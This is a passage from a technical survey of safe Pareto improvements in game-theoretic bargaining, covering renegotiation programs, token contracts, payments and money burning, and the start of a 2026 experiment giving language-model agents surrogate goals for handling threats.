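Player 1 therefore never loses, whichever of these cases is most likely. If no match is possible, player 1 gains nothing either, so DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that an indifferent player will choose to renegotiate. They find this plausible because renegotiation creates more opportunities to coordinate.

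The assumption about punishment is easy to violate by accident. The accommodating program from the scheduling problem chooses slot 2 unless the other program is "always slot 1". If this rule is read literally, the program compares texts. A renegotiation program with the default "always slot 1" has a different text, so the accommodating program chooses slot 2 and the meeting fails. The first person loses 3 by being willing to renegotiate.

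Suppose the first person thinks this will happen with probability $x$, and expects with probability $y$ to gain 1 by turning a clash into a meeting in slot 3. Renegotiating is then worthwhile only if $y>3x$. In the scheduling story, the first person demands slot 1 because the accommodating program has a probability of more than 1/3. That makes $3x$ greater than 1, and since $y$ can't exceed 1, renegotiating can't be worthwhile. The second person could avoid this problem by writing a program that treats a renegotiation program like the default inside it. The assumption in effect requires everyone to expect such programs.

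The result also does not determine which replacement a player will propose, so the SPI selection problem recurs one stage later. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024), a summary of the paper for an online forum, gives the example of two parties who would both rather settle a territorial dispute by lottery than by war. One will accept only a lottery in which its chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war, while the other will accept only a fair coin toss. Because their proposals differ, they go to war.

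### Offering a set of outcomes

To make a match more likely, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program offer a whole set of replacements. Their second algorithm, conditional set-valued renegotiation, works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program uses the same kind of algorithm. If not, it plays its default against the other program.
2. Otherwise, it works out the default outcome $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$, as before.
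3. It determines which replacements each player would accept, and takes the overlap of the two sets. Every replacement in a player's set must be at least as good for both players as $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$.
4. If the sets overlap, a fixed selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap. The outcome must be efficient within the overlap, meaning that no other outcome there is better for one player and at least as good for the other.
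5. It plays its owner's part in the chosen outcome, or in $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ if the sets don't overlap.

Suppose the territory is worth 100, each side would lose 50 by fighting, and the stronger side would win with probability 0.7. War is worth 20 to the stronger side and −20 to the weaker. The stronger side wants a lottery worth 70 to itself and 30 to the weaker side, while the weaker side wants a coin toss worth 50 to each. The stronger side could stop insisting on its lottery and accept any outcome that is better than war for both and gives the weaker side at most 30. The weaker side could accept any outcome that is better than war for both and gives the stronger side at most 50. The best outcome acceptable to both is worth 50 to the stronger side and 30 to the weaker. They waste a fifth of the territory's value, but they avoid war without either side accepting the other's idea of a fair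 lottery.

A player who offers a set of outcomes might still get its favourite one. In the scheduling problem, the first person might accept any outcome that is worth at most 1 to the second. If the second person likewise accepts any outcome that is worth at most 1 to the first, they end up with 1 each. If the second person also accepts a meeting in slot 1, the first person can get 3.

The players still need a common selection rule, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that they have no reason to disagree about which one to use. Suppose that a rule tends to favour the first player. The second player can respond by offering a narrower set, and if both offer only the outcome that another rule would have selected, they get that outcome under any rule. Any bargaining over the rule therefore turns into bargaining over the sets, and a player should expect to do equally well under every rule. DiGiovanni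 and colleagues compare the choice to agreeing on a programming language, where the players have to choose the same one but neither minds which it is.

The algorithm is called "conditional" because a player's set can depend on the other player's rule for choosing a set. Suppose that in the scheduling problem the overlap would contain a lottery worth 2 to the first person and 0.8 to the second, and that the first person adds slot 3, worth 1 to each. If the second person would accept either, neither outcome is better for both, so the selection rule might now pick slot 3, leaving the first person with 1 instead of 2. But if the second person would accept slot 3 and not the lottery, adding slot 3 turns a failed meeting into a successful one. A player with a fixed set has to weigh these cases against each other, while a player with a conditional set can add slot 3 only where it helps.

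### A floor under failed bargains

The second main result puts a limit on how badly a bargain can fail. Let $E$ be the set of Pareto-efficient outcomes of the game. Player $i$'s floor is its lowest payoff in any of them:

$$m_i=\min_{\mathbf{a}\in E}u_i(\mathbf{a}).$$

DiGiovanni and colleagues call the pair $(m_1,m_2)$ the Pareto meet minimum, following the economist Matthew Rabin. It is what each player would get by conceding the most that any efficient agreement could require.

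For example, in the armed part of the Demand Game, each country has an army and chooses only whether to demand the desert. If both demand it, they go to war and get −5 each. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. Every outcome except war is efficient. Each country's lowest payoff in an efficient outcome is 0, which it gets when only the other country demands the desert, so the floor is (0, 0), compared with (−5, −5) for war.

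No cell of the table has the payoffs (0, 0), but the countries can get them on average from a joint lottery with a 1/6 chance of war and a 5/6 chance of mutual restraint. The paper's results assume a continuous range of actions so that such intermediate outcomes exist. If armed restraint and war are the only options, replacing war with the floor lowers the probability of war from 1 to 1/6.

The floor can be much less useful in other games:

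| Game | Payoffs if both insist | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling problem | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Chicken, with the payoffs given earlier | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Demand Game, armed actions only | −5, −5 | 0, 0 |
| Demand Game, all actions | −5, −5 | −5, −5 |

In the full Demand Game, a country can invade an unarmed neighbour, for payoffs of 5 and −5. No other outcome gives the invader as much, so the invasion is efficient and lowers the floor to −5 for both countries. The guarantee is then worth nothing, even though neither commission would ever go without an army. The SPI from 2022 does better in this game because it replaces war with an unarmed clash worth 1 to each country.

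The floor matters most in a case Macé and colleagues describe, where two parties would each rather yield to any demand than suffer mutual annihilation. In that case, the floor rules out annihilation.

### Why each player accepts the floor

Suppose that player $i$'s program would lead to outcome $\mathbf{a}$ against a certain counterpart $j$, after any renegotiation. DiGiovanni and colleagues extend the program by adding to its set every outcome $\tilde{\mathbf{a}}$ such that

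$$u_i(\tilde{\mathbf{a}})\geq\max\{m_i,u_i(\mathbf{a})\}\quad\text{and}\quad u_j(\tilde{\mathbf{a}})=\max\{m_j,u_j(\mathbf{a})\}.$$

If $j$'s payoff would otherwise be below $j$'s floor, player $i$ offers to raise it to the floor and no further. If Aliceland and Bobbesia would otherwise go to war, Aliceland adds the outcomes that give Bobbesia 0 and Aliceland anything from 0 to 2. Bobbesia adds the outcomes that give Aliceland 0 and Bobbesia anything from 0 to 2. The only payoff pair in both additions is (0, 0).

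The theorem states that each player weakly prefers the extended version of its program, whatever the program was, and that if both players use extended versions, both get at least their floors. It relies on three assumptions besides the continuous range of actions:

- Programs that never renegotiate respond to a renegotiating program as they would to its default.
- Each player is certain that the other won't punish the extension. If player $i$ extends its set, $j$'s program may respond by adding some of the same outcomes to its own set, but it makes no other change.
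- The selection rule is transitive. If the overlap gains outcomes that are at least as good for both players as the one that the rule would have picked, the new pick is at least as good for both as the old one. A rule that picks the highest total payoff has this property, as long as it breaks ties consistently.

The proof is again by cases. If $j$'s set contains none of the added outcomes, the overlap doesn't change and neither does the result. If it contains some of them and the players would otherwise have failed to agree, they now get one of the added outcomes, all of which are at least as good for both. If they would have agreed anyway, the new agreement is at least as good for both by transitivity. So the extension never hurts either player. When both extend their sets, the sets overlap at or above the floor, so the players can't end up below it. The same argument works with more than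 two players.

Each player gets at least the larger of its default payoff and its floor, whatever the default programs were. In the territorial dispute, where the lowest payoff in an efficient division is 0, the stronger side is guaranteed at least 20 and the weaker side at least 0.

Most steps in this proof show only that a player doesn't lose. The same argument would show that a player doesn't lose if it instead adds only its own favourite outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge this, and assume that among programs with the same expected payoff, players choose the one that accepts more outcomes. The floor depends on this tie-breaking rule as well as on beliefs.

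Others had proposed the same floor before. Rabin showed that players who can talk before a game are guaranteed at least these payoffs if they know each other's strategies, but not if they may be wrong about them. According to Macé and colleagues, Yudkowsky described a bargaining procedure in 2013 that guarantees the floor if everyone uses it, but he did not prove that each party would want to use it. The newer result allows for mistaken beliefs and gives each player a reason to take part, but it requires the players to commit independently and have complete information about all the payoffs.

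### Why the guarantee goes no higher

Offering more than the floor makes agreement more likely, but it also gives the counterpart a reason to accept fewer outcomes. Suppose that after a clash Aliceland offers just the floor, accepting only outcomes worth at most 0 to Bobbesia. Bobbesia then loses nothing by accepting Aliceland's favourite outcome, worth 2 to Aliceland and 0 to Bobbesia. If Aliceland also accepts an outcome worth 1 to each, Bobbesia does better by refusing Aliceland's favourite.

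Both countries may reason this way and get stuck at the floor. Repeated renegotiation doesn't necessarily help. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider programs that renegotiate for any fixed number of rounds, with each round's result serving as the default for the next. They prove that under some beliefs consistent with all the theorem's assumptions, every round makes both players strictly better off, yet the final payoffs can be arbitrarily close to the floor. This holds for bargaining problems in general, meaning games in which at most one player can get its best payoff.

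In the armed part of the Demand Game, the construction might run for ten rounds. Aliceland believes that by the last round Bobbesia will almost certainly accept an outcome that gives Aliceland 1.9, which leaves 0.1 for Bobbesia if the agreement is efficient. Aliceland therefore raises its offer by 0.01 per round and stops at 0.1. Bobbesia believes the same about Aliceland and does the same. Each round improves on the last, but the countries finish with 0.1 each when they could have had 1 each.

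The set-valued algorithm therefore solves only part of the SPI selection problem. In the earlier dispute, Aliceland wanted to replace war with payoffs of 2 and 0, while Bobbesia wanted 1 each. Suppose Aliceland accepts any improvement on war that gives Bobbesia at most 0, and Bobbesia accepts any that gives Aliceland at most 1. With a suitable lottery they get 1 and 0, so each gets less than under the SPI it wanted, but much more than the −5 from war. Unlike the compliant policy that Oesterheld and Conitzer suggested, this doesn't oblige either country to accept whatever SPI the other demands, but they still disagree over how to share the remaining gains.

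### Counterparts who bargain harder

Both results depend mainly on the assumptions about punishment, and critics have concentrated on those assumptions. DiGiovanni defends them roughly as follows. Suppose A offers B a fallback outcome only if B doesn't bargain harder against parties that use SPIs. Then A shouldn't expect B to bargain harder, because B would lose the fallback that would have made harder bargaining attractive.

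DiGiovanni credits James Faville and Lukas Finnveden with the objection that B may not look at A's program in such detail. If an agent adjusts its demands to the details of a counterpart's program, the counterpart has an incentive to write details that extract concessions. To protect itself, the agent might respond only to a broad feature, such as whether the counterpart uses SPIs at all. An agent that has opted out of SPIs might then demand more from everyone who hasn't, perhaps because it takes willingness to renegotiate as a sign of weakness. The threat of losing the fallback deters such an agent less, since it was not going to receive the fallback anyway.

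Finnveden also found a problem in the second algorithm. The defence works only if A's offer is conditional, but the extended program offers the floor to any counterpart that uses the same kind of algorithm, however aggressively that counterpart renegotiates. As DiGiovanni puts it, such a counterpart has little to lose by becoming more aggressive.

The armed part of the Demand Game shows how large the effect can be. Suppose Bobbesia expects Aliceland's program to settle for 1 each after a clash, but thinks that if Bobbesia held out, the program would give way completely with probability $q$, leaving Aliceland with 0 and Bobbesia with 2. Without a floor, holding out leads to war whenever Aliceland doesn't give way, so it is worth $2q-5(1-q)$ to Bobbesia, which is better than a sure 1 only if $q$ is above 6/7. If Aliceland's program offers the floor regardless, holding out is worth $2q$, which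 is better than 1 whenever $q$ is above 1/2. When $q$ is between 1/2 and 6/7, the offer therefore gives Bobbesia a reason to hold out, and Aliceland gets 0 instead of 1, even though the offer was supposed to leave it no worse off.

The proposed repair is for Aliceland's program to add the floor outcomes only if Bobbesia's program doesn't narrow its own set in response. If Bobbesia's program would have accepted 1 each from the unextended program but refuses it from the extended one, Bobbesia loses the floor outcomes and faces war again. DiGiovanni thinks the change looks straightforward but still has to confirm that it works formally.

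Macé and colleagues originally called the assumptions about beliefs mild, but in July 2026 they revised the forum summary to call them arguably strong. In a note to readers, they accept Finnveden's point that the argument against punishment is questionable for the extension as the paper defines it. They outline the conditional version as a promising fix, though they are not very confident that it works, and they plan to release a corrected paper.

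The repair deals with a program that becomes tougher when it sees the offer. It doesn't obviously answer Kovařík's objection, since a player who expects the offer may write a tougher program from the start. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. In the armed part of the Demand Game, a country that expects a clash to end at the floor never does worse by demanding the desert. If both countries therefore always demand it, each gets 0. This satisfies the theorem, but each would have averaged 5/6 in the original game's randomised equilibrium, where the fear of war made demands rare.

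## Contracts built on symbolic games, 2022 to 2026

Renegotiation programs work only if each side can read the other's program and determine how it would have bargained. Governments, companies and people can rarely give each other that access, but they can sign contracts, and several schemes for safe Pareto improvements need little more. In most of these schemes, the parties first play a game with symbolic moves, such as words on slips of paper, and a contract turns the result into real actions.

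### Playing with tokens

Oesterheld and Conitzer described the first such scheme in 2022 and called it "perfect coordination". The principals invent new moves, called tokens, which have no effect of their own. They draw up two payoff tables for the tokens. The first, $\mathbf{u}^s$, lists the payoffs the representatives should pursue, and the principals can fill it in however they like. The second, $\mathbf{u}^e$, lists the payoffs the principals themselves will get. These must be feasible, meaning that some lottery over the outcomes of the original game produces them on average.

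In the armed part of the Demand Game, the parliaments could tell their commissions to choose between two tokens as if these were DM and RM, including the usual payoff of −5 for a clash. If both commissions choose the token for DM, both countries actually play RM, so neither demands the desert and each gets 1. Any other pair of tokens leads to the matching real actions. The commissions face the same payoff table as before, so by the isomorphism assumption they bargain as they would have anyway, but a clash no longer leads to war. Unlike the SPI with unarmed actions, this one would work even if neither country could do without an army.

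The scheme requires more coordination from the representatives, who must choose tokens, see each other's choices and then carry out a joint plan, which may include a shared lottery. The extra coordination also mustn't change what the outcomes are worth. In Chicken it might, because drivers who win their friends' admiration by taking a grave risk may get none if a contract has removed the risk.

Since the principals can replace a single outcome, they only need to know whether any outcome that could happen by default is inefficient. To test an outcome with payoffs $\mathbf{y}$, a computer looks for probabilities $p_{\mathbf{a}}$, one for each outcome $\mathbf{a}$ of the original game, that maximise

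$$\sum_i\Big(\sum_{\mathbf{a}} p_{\mathbf{a}}u_i(\mathbf{a})-y_i\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{\mathbf{a}} p_{\mathbf{a}}u_i(\mathbf{a})\geq y_i\ \text{ for every player } i.$$

If the maximum is above zero, the lottery is better than $\mathbf{y}$ for somebody and worse for nobody, so the principals have found an SPI. The maximization is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time, and one program per default outcome is enough.

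Some improvements remain out of reach, however. Oesterheld and Conitzer show this with a game in which each player has three actions. Two of them, a and b, form a game of Chicken:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | −5, −5 | 4, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 4 | 1, 1 |

If both players choose the third action, c, each gets 3. If only one does, that player gets −100 and the other gets 10. For both players, a and b each strictly dominate c, so the representatives choose between a and b. If (4, 0) and (0, 4) each happen with probability $p$, the default is worth at most 2 to each principal, while an agreement to play c gives each 3.

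No SPI can match that agreement. The outcomes (4, 0) and (0, 4) are efficient, because no lottery gives one player more without giving the other less, so an SPI has to leave both unchanged. It can replace only (−5, −5) and (1, 1), with 3 each at best, so each principal gets at most $3-2p$ on average. If $p$ is 1/4, each gets 2.5 instead of 3. The principals give up 0.5 each so that even one who is certain of winning has no reason to refuse the SPI.

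### Promises that others can check

Under perfect coordination, the commissions still pursue invented payoffs, so Bobbesia has to trust that Aliceland's commission really wants to avoid a clash that would not harm Aliceland. If the decision-makers themselves have a stake in the outcome, there may be no way to check this.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, first presented in 2025 and published at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2026, studies promises and uses no invented payoffs. Others can see whether a party has kept these promises, so a court can enforce them, or the parties may keep them to protect their reputations. The parties can also play the game themselves instead of appointing representatives.

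The simplest promise of this kind is disarmament, in which a player gives up certain actions. Suppose that Alice, a contract lawyer, is negotiating with Bob. Each makes a low, medium or high demand. Alice can also hide loopholes in the fine print, and Bob can insist on a simple contract, which limits the damage from loopholes but is less flexible. Whatever Alice demands, she does better by adding loopholes, so Bob insists on a simple contract. That leaves this bargaining problem, in which Alice chooses the row:

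| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 3, 3 | 3, 4 | 2, 6 |
| **Medium** | 4, 3 | 4, 4 | 1, 1 |
| **High** | 6, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If Alice promises their friends that she won't use loopholes, Bob no longer needs a simple contract. With a flexible contract and no loopholes, every payoff in the table is exactly 1 higher for both of them. The bargaining problem keeps its structure, so the promise is an SPI. In the robot example, a ban on stealing wasn't enough because it raised Player 1's payoffs unevenly. (With the published payoffs, Bob is actually indifferent between simple and flexible contracts once Alice has given up loopholes. The argument needs him to gain at least slightly from flexibility.)

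Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that deciding whether a given disarmament is an SPI is as hard as the graph isomorphism problem, which asks whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their points. Computer scientists commonly believe that this problem is neither solvable in polynomial time nor NP-complete. The result holds even in two-player games where only one player gives up a single action. Deciding whether a game has any disarmament SPI is NP-complete, even if only one player can disarm.

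### Token games with real stakes

The token games in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* have only one payoff table, which lists what the players will really get. The main example is a dispute between two countries over a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each country claims either the full seaway, including the other's territory, or only the disputed part. It also chooses whether to announce the claim or send its navy.

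A country that alone claims the other's territory faces international outrage, and announcing a partial claim strictly dominates both ways of claiming everything. By default, the countries therefore make partial claims and choose only how to assert them:

| | Announce | Send navy |
|---|---|---|
| **Announce** | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **Send navy** | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

If both countries expect to win 5, no single agreement can satisfy them, because no outcome of the full game has a total payoff above 7. That total occurs when both claim the full seaway and only one sends its navy, which gives that country 8 and the other −1. The countries can use these outcomes in a contract that works as follows:

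1. Each country writes "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers at the same time. If they aren't in the same room, they can use a cryptographic method that hides each choice until both have chosen.
2. A random draw that both can observe picks an outcome from the lottery that the contract prescribes for that pair of tokens.
3. Both countries carry out their parts, and anyone can check that they did.

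| Tokens | Payoffs by default | Payoffs under the contract | Prescribed lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce, announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | 20%: both announce partial claims. 80%: both claim everything, and a fair coin decides which one sends its navy |
| Navy, announce | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | Both claim everything. The first sends its navy with probability 2/3, otherwise the second does |
| Announce, navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 | The same with the roles reversed |
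| Navy, navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | 50%: both announce partial claims. 50%: both send their navies to the disputed part |

Each payoff $v$ becomes $0.6v+2$, so the token game is isomorphic to the default game and none of its payoffs is lower than the original. However, the contract is safe only on average over the draws, because a country that would have won 5 for certain now has a one-in-three chance of getting −1.

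When both countries choose "navy", they actually go to war half the time. The war has to be real because there are no invented payoffs to make a clash unattractive. After a clash, both countries would like to cancel the contract, and if they expected to do so, both would choose "navy" from the start. The contract must therefore bind them even when both want to cancel it.

In return, the contract largely avoids Kovařík's objection that parties will bargain harder once a clash is harmless. Whatever policies the two countries follow, each one's average payoff under the contract is 0.6 times what it would have been without it, plus 2, so the contract doesn't change which policies are best.

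Far fewer games allow an SPI of this kind than under perfect coordination. The same formula, $m_iv_i+b_i$ with $m_i>0$, has to transform every payoff of player $i$ without lowering any of them. The payoffs of an efficient default outcome can't change. If a player has two different payoffs that can't change, the formula has to leave all of that player's payoffs unchanged, since only one straight line runs through two points. A single fixed payoff between the player's lowest and highest payoffs has the same effect, because any other line through it would lower the payoffs on one side.

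It follows that a two-player game has such an SPI if none of its default outcomes is efficient. It has none if two or more different default payoff pairs are efficient. If exactly one pair is efficient, whether the game has such an SPI depends on where that pair lies in each player's range. In the Demand Game, (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) are all efficient, so no token contract with real stakes can improve on it. Aliceland and Bobbesia can prevent their war with invented payoffs, but not with real stakes, which are easier to verify.

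For any number of players, a linear program can determine whether such a contract exists. If the players have no shared lottery, so that each pair of tokens must lead to one definite outcome, the search takes polynomial time for any fixed number of players.

### Acting on what one would have done

Players can achieve more if they can credibly reveal what they would have done by default. For example, if everyone knows that a player intends to follow the advice in a forthcoming paper, the player can promise to take a particular action for each piece of advice the paper might give. Once the paper is out, others can check whether the player kept the promise. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* calls this default remapping.

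If all players can do this, an SPI exists whenever some possible default outcome is inefficient, and the players can achieve the same improvements as under perfect coordination. They can therefore prevent war in the Demand Game. They don't need the isomorphism assumption, because only what they would have done in the original game matters. Renegotiation programs use the same idea, with source code as evidence of what each side would have done.

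One player can sometimes remap alone. In the Complicated Temptation Game, Player 1 promises that her robot won't steal but will work on the project it would have chosen if it were stealing. She doesn't need to invent payoffs, because Robot 1 doesn't choose its project again and Robot 2 faces the same bargaining problem as before. Deciding whether a game allows such a one-sided SPI is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. It may be harder than those problems, because it requires ruling out any other isomorphism that would leave someone worse off.

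### Burning money and paying each other

Most players can't reveal their defaults like this, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld looked for ways to make token contracts with real stakes work in more games. They let the players destroy value, pay each other, or trade with an outsider. Sauerberg described the work as ongoing in a March talk for the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026), and the results appeared in November.

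One of their examples is Chicken with Concede, the game in which the second driver can also concede:

| | Straight | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Straight** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

A plain token contract can't improve on this game. The outcome (1, 5) is efficient, and 1 lies in the middle of the first driver's range, so the contract can't change the first driver's payoffs and would have to raise only the second driver's. But only a guaranteed crash gives the first driver exactly −9, and it gives the second driver −9 as well.

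The drivers can get around this if they can commit to destroying value, which economists call burning money. When both choose the token for "straight", the first driver swerves, the second goes straight, and each then burns 10, which leaves them with −9 and −5. For the other pairs of tokens, lotteries between (1, 5) and (8, 0) can raise the second driver's payoff from 1 to about 2.1 and from 3 to about 3.6, without changing the first driver's. The first driver gains nothing in any of these cases. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that in any two-player game with no plain token SPI, burning money can help at most one player.

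With burning, a two-player game has a token SPI that preserves the bargaining problem if none of its default outcomes is efficient. Such an SPI also exists if exactly one payoff pair is efficient, that pair gives a player their best default payoff, and that player has at least one other default payoff.

Payments between the drivers achieve much more. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's contract for this game, mentioned earlier, turns every payoff $v$ into $0.5v+2.5$. The drivers can produce the new payoffs as follows:

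| Tokens | Payoffs by default | Payoffs under the contract | How the drivers produce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, straight | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | They crash with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise |
| Straight, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | The second concedes, and the first pays 3 |
| Swerve, straight | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | The second concedes, and the first pays 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | The second concedes, and the first pays 4 |

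The contract moves each payoff halfway toward 5, the most a driver could get by default. A symmetric contract can't move the payoffs any further, because in three of the rows the drivers already share the largest available total, 8.

With payments, the total payoff is what matters, because the drivers can divide it however they like. If no default outcome reaches the highest total in the full game, an SPI always exists, because the players can take the smallest gap between that total and any default outcome's total and share it equally in every outcome. In Chicken with Concede the smallest gap is 2, so the drivers could also add 1 to each driver's payoff in every outcome. If some default outcomes do reach the highest total, an SPI exists only if some player gets the same payoff in all of them, that payoff is the player's best or worst, and the player gets a different payoff in at least one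 other default outcome.

This can work even if the game has no dominated actions. Suppose the second driver can't concede, but the first gets 6 instead of 5 for winning. Only that outcome reaches the highest total payoff, 7, and 6 is the first driver's best payoff. A contract can then raise the first driver's payoffs from −9 to −6, from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 3.6, and leave the second driver's unchanged. If winning is worth 5 to both, however, every outcome except the crash has a total of 6, so payments can't improve the game. They can't improve the Demand Game either, for the same reason.

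### Selling the cost of a conflict

In such games, the contract could prevent the crash, but the players can't keep what they save without changing the game between them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that they sell it in advance to an outsider. For the version of Chicken in which winning is worth 5 to both, the arrangement works as follows:

1. The drivers agree that, whatever tokens they choose, they will both swerve.
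2. They agree to make payments that leave each of them with the default payoff for their tokens. If both choose "straight", each has 3 from swerving and hands over 12, which leaves −9.
3. They create a security, a financial asset that entitles its holder to those 24. It pays nothing after any other pair of tokens.
4. They sell the security to an outside bettor, split the price equally and then choose their tokens.

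Each driver's payoff is now the default payoff plus half the price, so any positive price gives an SPI. If the bettor expects the randomised equilibrium, in which each driver goes straight with probability 1/6, the security is worth 2/3. At that price, each driver's average payoff in this equilibrium rises from 8/3 to 3.

The same method works for the Demand Game. The two countries' payoffs total 2 under mutual restraint and −10 in war, so the security pays 12 if the tokens clash. If the four armed outcomes are equally likely and the bettor pays a fair price of 3, each country's average payoff rises from −0.5 to 1. The original SPI with unarmed actions gave the same average.

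The arrangement is the reverse of insurance, because the players receive a fixed sum first and pay out if things go badly. Only the bettor needs a forecast. An SPI exists in almost every game under this scheme. The exceptions are games whose default outcomes all have the same total and in which no other outcome has a higher total. If the bettor pays the full expected value, the players' average total under the bettor's forecast equals the highest total in the game.

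Selling the security mustn't affect how the players choose their tokens. They therefore can't make other commitments before the sale, because they could raise the price by committing to clash more often. They also keep the price hidden in escrow until they have played, so that they learn nothing about each other from it. The bettor must be unable to influence the game, which may be hard to guarantee because the bettor profits from a clash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also assume that the players can pay any amount without loss, but two countries that owe a stranger the full cost of a war might refuse to pay.

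If no outsider is willing to make a forecast, two separate groups of players can swap securities. Each group then receives whatever the other would have wasted, and no one has to estimate any probabilities.

### How often random games allow an improvement

To compare the methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games of each square size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. They drew every payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 and removed strictly dominated actions. For each method, they then looked for the SPI that would raise the players' total payoff the most if all the remaining outcomes were equally likely.

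| Method | Games with an SPI | Average gain in total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Invented payoffs, as in 2022 | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| One agreed outcome or lottery | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| Token contract | 9.0% | 0.046 |
| One agreed outcome or lottery, with payments | 10.1% | 0.050 |
| Token contract with burning | 10.6% | 0.049 |
| Invented payoffs with payments | 12.1% | 0.053 |
| Token contract with payments | 46.3% | 0.151 |

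The average gains count games without an SPI as zero. For comparison, the average total payoff in a cell of these games is 1. Among games with an SPI, the average gain is about 0.33 for token contracts with payments and 0.51 for plain token contracts, so payments mostly add games with less to gain. The results look similar if payoffs follow a normal distribution. If players also rule out actions that a mixture of others strictly dominates, the share for token contracts with payments rises to 51.6%.

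Most of the advantage of payments comes from SPIs that help only one side. In 33% of all games, a token contract with payments can benefit one player but not the other. Both players can gain in about 13% of games, compared with 8% for plain token contracts. A player who gains nothing has no reason to refuse the contract and no particular reason to sign it. The player who gains often can't offer the other a fixed fee for signing, because the fee would leave the payer worse off in the outcome that the contract couldn't improve.

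Payments also make the SPI selection problem worse, because they let the players divide the gains in many ways. In games where both players can gain, they prefer different SPIs 63% of the time under token contracts with payments, compared with 3% with the invented payoffs of 2022.

The experiment tested every method on the same games, so it fairly compares how widely the methods apply. But its percentages are a poor guide to real disputes. Independent random payoffs almost never give two outcomes the same total, while disputes over how to divide something often do. In the Demand Game and the symmetric version of Chicken, payments achieve nothing because of such ties, so 46% may be far too high for disputes of that kind.

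Many of the random games aren't bargaining problems. In about five out of six games with a plain token SPI, one agreed outcome or lottery is at least as good for both players as anything that could happen by default, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The estimated gains also depend on the assumption that all remaining outcomes are equally likely, but capable negotiators might clash much less often than that implies. Because a computer calculated every contract and nobody played the games, the experiment couldn't test whether players treat a token game like the real one.

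## Tests with language-model agents, 2026

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) works only if representatives bargain over a harmless clash just as they would over a harmful one. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models do this in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. As far as they know, they were the first to run an experiment on surrogate goals or SPIs.

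The agents' surrogate goal was to prevent money from being burned, just as the surrogate goal in Baumann's 2017 post was to prevent the platinum sphere. Suppose Bob lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions, and Alice threatens to spend 100 dollars on advertisements attacking the business unless it leaves the local market. Bob can tell his agent to treat Alice burning 100 dollars as exactly as bad as her spending 100 dollars on the advertisements, so that she can threaten to burn the money instead.

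### How exact the match has to be

The agent has to match the surrogate threat to the original one by what each would cost the threatener. In one of the paper's examples, an airline wants Miami's airport to cut its landing fees by 30,000 dollars. The airline could threaten to cancel a route, which would cost the airline 100,000 dollars and the airport 6.5 million dollars a year. The matching surrogate threat is to burn 100,000 dollars. The airport's agent should give in to this threat as often as it would to the threat of cancellation, even though the burning would cost the airport nothing.

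If both threats work equally well, the threatener has no reason to choose the harmless one. DiGiovanni addresses this with a more general condition. A target's policy is $\alpha$-concession-equivalent if the target is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat that costs the threatener $c$ as to an equally credible ordinary threat that costs $\alpha c$. If $\alpha$ is slightly above 1, the threatener saves a little by choosing the surrogate threat. A higher $\alpha$ can compensate threateners who aren't sure that the target will respond as promised.

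Oesterheld and colleagues aimed for $\alpha=1$. They could also have made the agent give in less often to ordinary threats, but then a threatener who overlooked the surrogate goal would face a more stubborn agent than Bob intended. They chose the exact match partly because they thought it was harder to achieve.

Small errors by the agent can change which threat a threatener makes. Suppose Alice's demand is worth 100 dollars to her, Bob's agent gives in to a 100-dollar threat half the time, and Alice always carries out a threat that fails. Threatening the advertisements is then worth 0 to her on average. If the agent gives in to the surrogate threat only 47% of the time, threatening to burn 100 dollars is worth −6 dollars, so Alice goes back to threatening the advertisements. To make the surrogate threat equally attractive, Bob would have to let her get the same 47% success rate by threatening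 to burn about 89 dollars, which means an $\alpha$ of about 1.13.

### The scenarios

The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, reviewed each one twice and corrected most of them. They gave it topics ranging from burglary and online fraud to trade wars and military coups. In 69 of the scenarios, carrying out the ordinary threat would be immoral for reasons beyond the economic damage, such as violence or lying.

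Each scenario has a context and three alternative threats, and the agent decides only whether to give in. In one scenario, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to pay for an entry in its business directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. The surrogate threat is to burn as much of the company's own money as spreading the rumours would cost. The third threat is to do something pointless, such as spend the same sum on baking pineapple pizzas, and the agent should always ignore it.

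Before adding a surrogate goal, the researchers had to change how the models responded to threats in general. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat. Such a model already treats ordinary and surrogate threats alike, so implementing a surrogate goal in it is trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as frequently as to ordinary ones, which would have looked like having a surrogate goal when they were merely ignoring what the threat was about. The researchers therefore told the models to give in to highly effective threats and to ignore silly or unbelievable ones, with examples of each. The experiment shows whether a model can respond to two threats in the same way, but not how often a sensible agent should give in.

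### Four methods

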